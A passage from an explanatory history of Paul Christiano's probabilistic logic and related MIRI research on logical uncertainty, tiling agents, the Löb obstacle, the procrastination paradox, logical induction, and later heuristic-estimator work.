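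Christiano answered that the 2013 system also assigns a positive probability to its axioms being inconsistent, and said he was optimistic that other ideas could make this kind of error arbitrarily small. Demski had tried a version that accepts a sentence of the form "there is a number with this property" only after it has accepted a specific example. This version never accepts that there is a proof of a contradiction, since arithmetic can refute each supposed example. But Demski found it unsatisfying because its probabilities were not obviously correct.

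All these coherent functions are uncomputable once they include the axioms of arithmetic. Demski responded by looking for programs whose probabilities approach a coherent function as they run. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues object that this constrains the probabilities at any particular time too little. A program could give an arbitrary probability to a claim about a computation until it had run the computation, then switch to 0 or 1, and still approach the right function, even though its probabilities were unreasonable for as long as anyone needed them.

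### Mathematics behind physical observations

Christiano also uses his report's framework to discuss how people learn about mathematics. In statistics, a latent structure is something not directly observed that explains patterns in the data, as a disease explains a patient's symptoms. Christiano treats mathematical theories as latent structure that constrains physical observations. For example, nobody observes the axioms of arithmetic, but together with a theory of how calculators work, they predict that a working calculator will show 56 for 7 × 8. The calculator's display can therefore be evidence about an abstract claim.

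The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers illustrates how a short calculation can change the probability of a mathematical claim. Each round of the test does a calculation on the number being tested, using a second number chosen at random. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time. About one in 92 numbers with 40 digits is prime, so 1/92 is a sensible initial probability that a randomly chosen 40-digit number is prime. Five passes in a row multiply the odds by at least 4^5, or 1,024, which raises the probability to about 92 percent or more. After ten passes it is above 99.99 percent. A logically omniscient reasoner would assign the claim probability 0 or 1 without running the test.

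A mathematical discovery can also be evidence for a theory of physics. Since 1859 astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for the difference, which physicists counted strongly in its favor. Only the calculation was new, and standard probability theory has difficulty describing this case because it assumes that the reasoner knew the result of the calculation all along. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

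Observations can support a mathematical theory only if its initial probability is above zero, because the usual updating rule never raises a probability from zero. Peano arithmetic is a difficult case because it has infinitely many axioms. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a modified version of Demski's method solves this by drawing computer programs that print lists of sentences, instead of the sentences themselves. A short program can print all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so the whole theory gets a positive probability.

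The abstract ends with the relevance of these ideas to general intelligence. The report cites a paper on Gödel machines, programs that rewrite their own code once they have proved that the change is an improvement. A program with reasonable probabilities for unproved claims might be able to act without waiting for a proof.

### Problems that later authors raised

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that suspending a rule until a proof is found leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. For example, the probabilities of the ten possible values for the digit of pi in position 10^100 must add up to 1. Giving each value 0.1 satisfies this, but so does giving 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. The objection applies to the relaxed rule by itself, and a good choice of initial probabilities could answer it. However, the abstract of Christiano's report states no guarantee about how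 accurate the algorithm's probabilities are before a proof is available.

People prefer 0.1 because each digit has appeared about a tenth of the time so far. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, published in 2016, separates this kind of reasoning from reasoning about logical relationships. A reasoner who notices that A implies B should make B at least as probable as A. A reasoner who cannot settle a claim, but knows that 90 percent of similar claims have been true, should give it a probability of about 90 percent. Reasoning from such frequencies depends on deciding which claims are similar, and consistency rules do not settle that.

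Another problem concerns updating on proofs. Suppose a reasoner gives φ probability 1/2 and has no view on A, so that A has probability 1/2 whether or not φ is true. A proof that A implies φ rules out the case where A is true and φ is false, which had probability 1/4, and the probability of φ rises to 2/3. Suppose the reasoner then finds a proof that φ implies another sentence B, about which it also had no view. This rules out the case where φ is true and B is false, which had probability 1/3, and the probability of φ falls back to 1/2.

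Someone who can keep finding suitable proofs could repeat this forever without ever showing the reasoner anything false. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, a later forum essay, argues that simple proof searches allow a "troll" to do this, and that the reasoner's beliefs may never settle, though it does not prove that this happens in all cases. The reasoner also fails to learn from the experience, because it gives probability zero to what is actually happening and so keeps treating the troll's success as extraordinary luck.

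## What MIRI did with the work and what replaced it

MIRI hoped the 2013 result would let an AI trust a successor at least as capable as itself. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Löb obstacle could not be called solved without a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. ℙ itself is not computable, and attempts at a worked example ran into several difficulties.

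### Agents that approve similar agents

In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied self-modification through "tiling" agents, an idea they had refined with Christiano and Bárász at the November 2012 workshop. An agent tiles if it approves building similar agents with the same goals, which then approve others in turn. According to its abstract, the paper shows technical ways around the Löb obstacle for agents that rely on proof, but leaves open how a self-modifying agent that relies on probabilities should decide.

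Yudkowsky argued for studying proof on the grounds that small risks accumulate. If each rewrite of a program independently has a 0.1 percent chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption in 1,000 rewrites is about 63 percent. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

Proofs also allow a division of labor that probabilities do not. In a proof-based design, one part of the agent can suggest an action and another can check the proof that the action is safe. The checker can ignore any other information the first part has, because further information never invalidates a proof. If the checker is given a 95 percent probability of safety instead, it cannot ignore that information, because some of it may lower the probability.

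### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It works out what to expect from each action by using probabilities conditional on taking that action. The probability that it ends up with nothing if it takes the $10 is

ℙ(it takes the $10 and ends up with nothing) / ℙ(it takes the $10)

If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, and the laws of probability allow it to believe anything about that choice. It might believe that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, in which case it takes the $5 and never finds out that it was wrong.

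The 2013 theory does not solve this problem, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post showed. P can give an action an infinitesimal probability instead of 0, so the fraction has a value, but that value can be wrong. Let G be a sentence with G ⇔ P('G') < 0.1, so that ℙ(G) = 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B pays $5. A is worth $9 on average. The reader described probabilities, apparently consistent with the theory, under which the agent is certain to choose B and certain that P gives G a probability above one half conditional on A. A then looks worth less than $5, so the agent chooses B. This can happen because the reflection principle makes P accurate only to within an infinitesimal, and the ratio of two infinitesimals can be any number.

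Another commenter, who had encountered similar problems, explained why it is difficult to impose a stronger requirement. We could require the agent's beliefs about its own probabilities to stay accurate conditional on choosing A. But an agent with accurate beliefs chooses A only if A is best, and here A is not best according to its beliefs.

The commenter suggested calculating the payoff of each action without conditioning on the agent's choice. Agents that do this reach a Nash equilibrium when they play each other, which means that no player can gain by changing only its own action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. These agents would betray each other, which the commenter did not want either.

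### Löb's theorem for probabilities

In April 2013 people on LessWrong began to discuss whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for probabilities. One version concerns a theory S that proves the laws of probability for P, and that proves P('φ') = 1 whenever it proves φ. Suppose that, for some claim Q, S also proves

if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q

We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q". Suppose P('L') is at least 0.95, and P also gives at least 0.95 to the claim that P('L') ≥ 0.95. Together, L and this claim imply Q. Each has at most a 5 percent chance of being false, so P('Q') is at least 0.9, and therefore Q is true. If S can prove that P gives the claim at least 0.95 whenever the claim is true, then S has proved L. S therefore proves P('L') = 1, and so proves Q, for any sentence Q.

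The 2013 function avoids the problem because it lacks this information. If ℙ(Q) = 0.5, then ℙ(L) must be exactly 0.95, but ℙ assigns a probability of at most 0.55 to P('L') ≥ 0.95. This allows self-trust about one claim at a time. For any particular Q, ℙ assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the statement that if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q is true. This holds because if ℙ(Q) is below 0.9, ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('Q') < 0.9, and otherwise Q itself has a probability of at least 0.9.

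To trust a smarter successor, an agent needs a statement about all sentences at once. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post that came out of work with Christiano and the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein, describes an attempt to find a function that gives its own reflection principle some positive probability, which repeated updating could then raise. The post proves that this is impossible for the exact principle. In the comments, one reader recalled that Christiano also had a proof against an approximate version, if the margin of error is small enough. Someone replied that the proof might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.

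### Procrastination

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care which day. It presses the button today unless it is certain that a successor will do so later, and each successor follows the same rule. If every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, nobody ever does.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that a reasoner with consistent beliefs about its own probabilities can fall into this trap. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device, derived from the 2013 logic, that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that can consult it. Let bₙ be the probability that someone presses the button on day n or later, and suppose bₙ is below 1. The probability that someone presses it after day n is then also below 1, so the agent on day n presses it, which makes bₙ equal to 1. This is a contradiction,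 so every bₙ must be 1. But then no agent has to press the button, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none does.

Fallenstein had found a similar failure in Christiano's logic in a 2014 working paper on procrastination. The failure is closely related to the violation of the Gaifman condition, since ℙ can assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button on some day while assigning probability 0 to each particular day.

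Readers disagreed about whether this matters. The paradox needs an endless line of agents, and one commenter found it hard to worry about infinite situations. The paradox may also disappear if pressing the button very late is worth almost nothing. In reply, someone asked whether a wonderful civilization that ended after some fixed time would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post about open problems after a later MIRI workshop, lists Christiano's logic among those that fail the procrastination test. Its author did not know whether the logic overcomes the Löb obstacle. By then, some proof-based agents could both pass the test and overcome the obstacle.

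### The 2014 research agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the problems MIRI planned to study. These included logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself without predicting everything it would do. Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict such an agent.

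The agenda cites Christiano's 2014 report for the standard definition of coherence and as the suggested reading on how a limited reasoner could approximate a coherent function. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that such a reasoner could treat any assignment of truth values as possible if it looks consistent so far, and discard it on finding a contradiction. They also cite the report and Demski's work as proposals for the initial probabilities of logical sentences, but find neither fully satisfactory.

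On Vingean reflection, they cite Fallenstein's 2014 paper as evidence that moving from proof to probability does not remove the difficulties. They write that many of the obstacles that follow from Gödel's work carry over to early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way".

MIRI released a fuller report on logical uncertainty in 2015, "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty", and stated in the abstract that there was no satisfactory theory yet. Its companion report on Vingean reflection focused on agents that use proofs. MIRI conceded in that abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on proofs, but called proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

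### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the search for the right initial probabilities with a test based on betting. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. The prices change each day, while a slow process proves theorems one by one.

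A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that is computable in polynomial time. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A profit or loss is possible if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out. A logical inductor is a computable process whose prices no trader can exploit.

This weakens the traditional ban on Dutch books. A reasoner can still lose some bets to a better-informed bookmaker, but no efficient method can keep winning without limit. For example, if the price of "the nth digit of pi is 7" stayed at 20 cents for ever larger n, but only a tenth of these digits were 7s, a trader could sell shares and make an average of about 10 cents on each. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

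Garrabrant and colleagues construct the prices by combining all the traders into one, giving weight to more of them each day, and finding prices at which the combined trader would gain nothing by trading. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler result that Kakutani's theorem extends. A program can find suitable prices because it only needs to approximate the fixed point for finitely many sentences each day.

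The sentence H, equivalent to P('H') < 0.3, shows the difference from the 2013 theory. The market version of H is "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents". If the price is 20 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer makes 80 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is false and a seller makes 40 cents. Traders could exploit a market that kept making either mistake, so the prices of these sentences approach 30 cents as n grows.

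A trader that bought whenever the price was even slightly below 30 cents, and sold otherwise, would still profit every day. The definition excludes this trader by requiring trades to change continuously with prices. A trader that switches from buying to selling at 30 cents must therefore trade very little near that price. The 2013 theory used open intervals for a similar reason.

A logical inductor's error is an ordinary number that shrinks over time, with no useful bound on how quickly, while ℙ's error about P('H') is infinitesimal. Each day's price is an ordinary fraction, and the sentence about it is either true or false. The inductor is uncertain because it has not yet computed its own price exactly, whereas no amount of calculation would resolve ℙ's uncertainty.

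Garrabrant and colleagues cite the 2013 paper as one way to formalize introspection, or knowing what one believes. They also prove that a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 0.9, it now gives the claim at least about 0.9. This is close to what MIRI wanted an agent to believe about a successor, but the result covers only later stages of the same inductor and holds only in the long run.

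Like ℙ, a logical inductor violates the Gaifman condition, as must any computable process that becomes coherent in the limit. Sawin and Demski had shown in 2013 that even a much weaker form of coherence conflicts with the condition if the process must also avoid certainty without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and does not direct its computation toward particular questions, as an agent would need to do when making a decision.

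### The dispute over relevance

Critics doubted that any of this would matter for real AI. In the discussion of the tiling paper, one critic compared its agents to other self-improving systems, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and thought that with so many possible models, MIRI was very unlikely to have chosen a relevant one. Yudkowsky answered that a formal model lets people say exactly what it lacks. Someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess even with infinite computing power, he argued, is confused about chess and has no hope of building a practical chess program.

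In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked twelve reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers while it considered a grant. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes assessments of a paper on proofs about proof systems and of "Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction. One reviewer of the first paper thought that a probabilistic reasoner would probably avoid problems with self-reference if it judged its own reliability by its track record, as people do. Another expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped.

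The objections to "Inductive Coherence" were more specific. One reviewer pointed out that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time and suspected that no procedure could tell how close its current answer was to the final one. Another noted that the algorithm could assign certainty to an unproved statement, as long as it would correct this with more time. A third thought the paper had missed relevant work on proof systems that yield probabilities by relaxing logical constraints, and pointed out that Christiano's 2014 report mentioned some of these systems.

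In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He defended logic as the best existing tool for describing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He argued that a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably not work well either. He thought the main disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research had a better chance of influencing which kind of AI came first.

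Christiano had doubts too. In his essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he accepted that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions. But the Open Philanthropy reviewer who was skeptical that self-reference would be an obstacle for practical AI cited the essay and agreed with it.

The reviewers' doubts seem to apply more strongly to the 2013 theory than to logical uncertainty in general. Any real system, whether or not it uses logic, has to act before it has worked out everything that follows from what it knows. The problem with exact self-trust depends much more on the reasoner requiring certainty about itself.

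### Later work

In 2024 MIRI began prioritizing policy and public communication over technical research, but work on trust between agents continued elsewhere. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats tiling as a test of rationality, arguing that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. He also asks when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions. As recently as June 2026, a LessWrong post on the safety of AI systems that keep learning linked to the tiling paper's announcement.

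Christiano returned to logical uncertainty at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded in 2021. In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022), he, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a way to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. The starting point is to treat two things as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

For example, a random 40-digit number n has about a one in 92 chance of being prime, so treating n and n + 2 as independent gives a chance of about one in 8,500 that both are prime. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, to about one in 5,600. Each argument revises the estimate without proving anything about a particular n. The paper leaves open whether any general method can accept good arguments like these without also accepting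 misleading ones. The same problem arose for reasoners who update on proofs chosen by a troll.

A 2024 paper by Christiano and four co-authors, "Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators", returned to the subject of beliefs about one's own beliefs. They argued that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could predict that an estimate was too low, it should already have raised that estimate. They explored several ways to make this idea precise, and for two estimation problems they found barriers to building an estimator whose errors average out to zero. They hoped a solution would help explain the behavior of neural networks.
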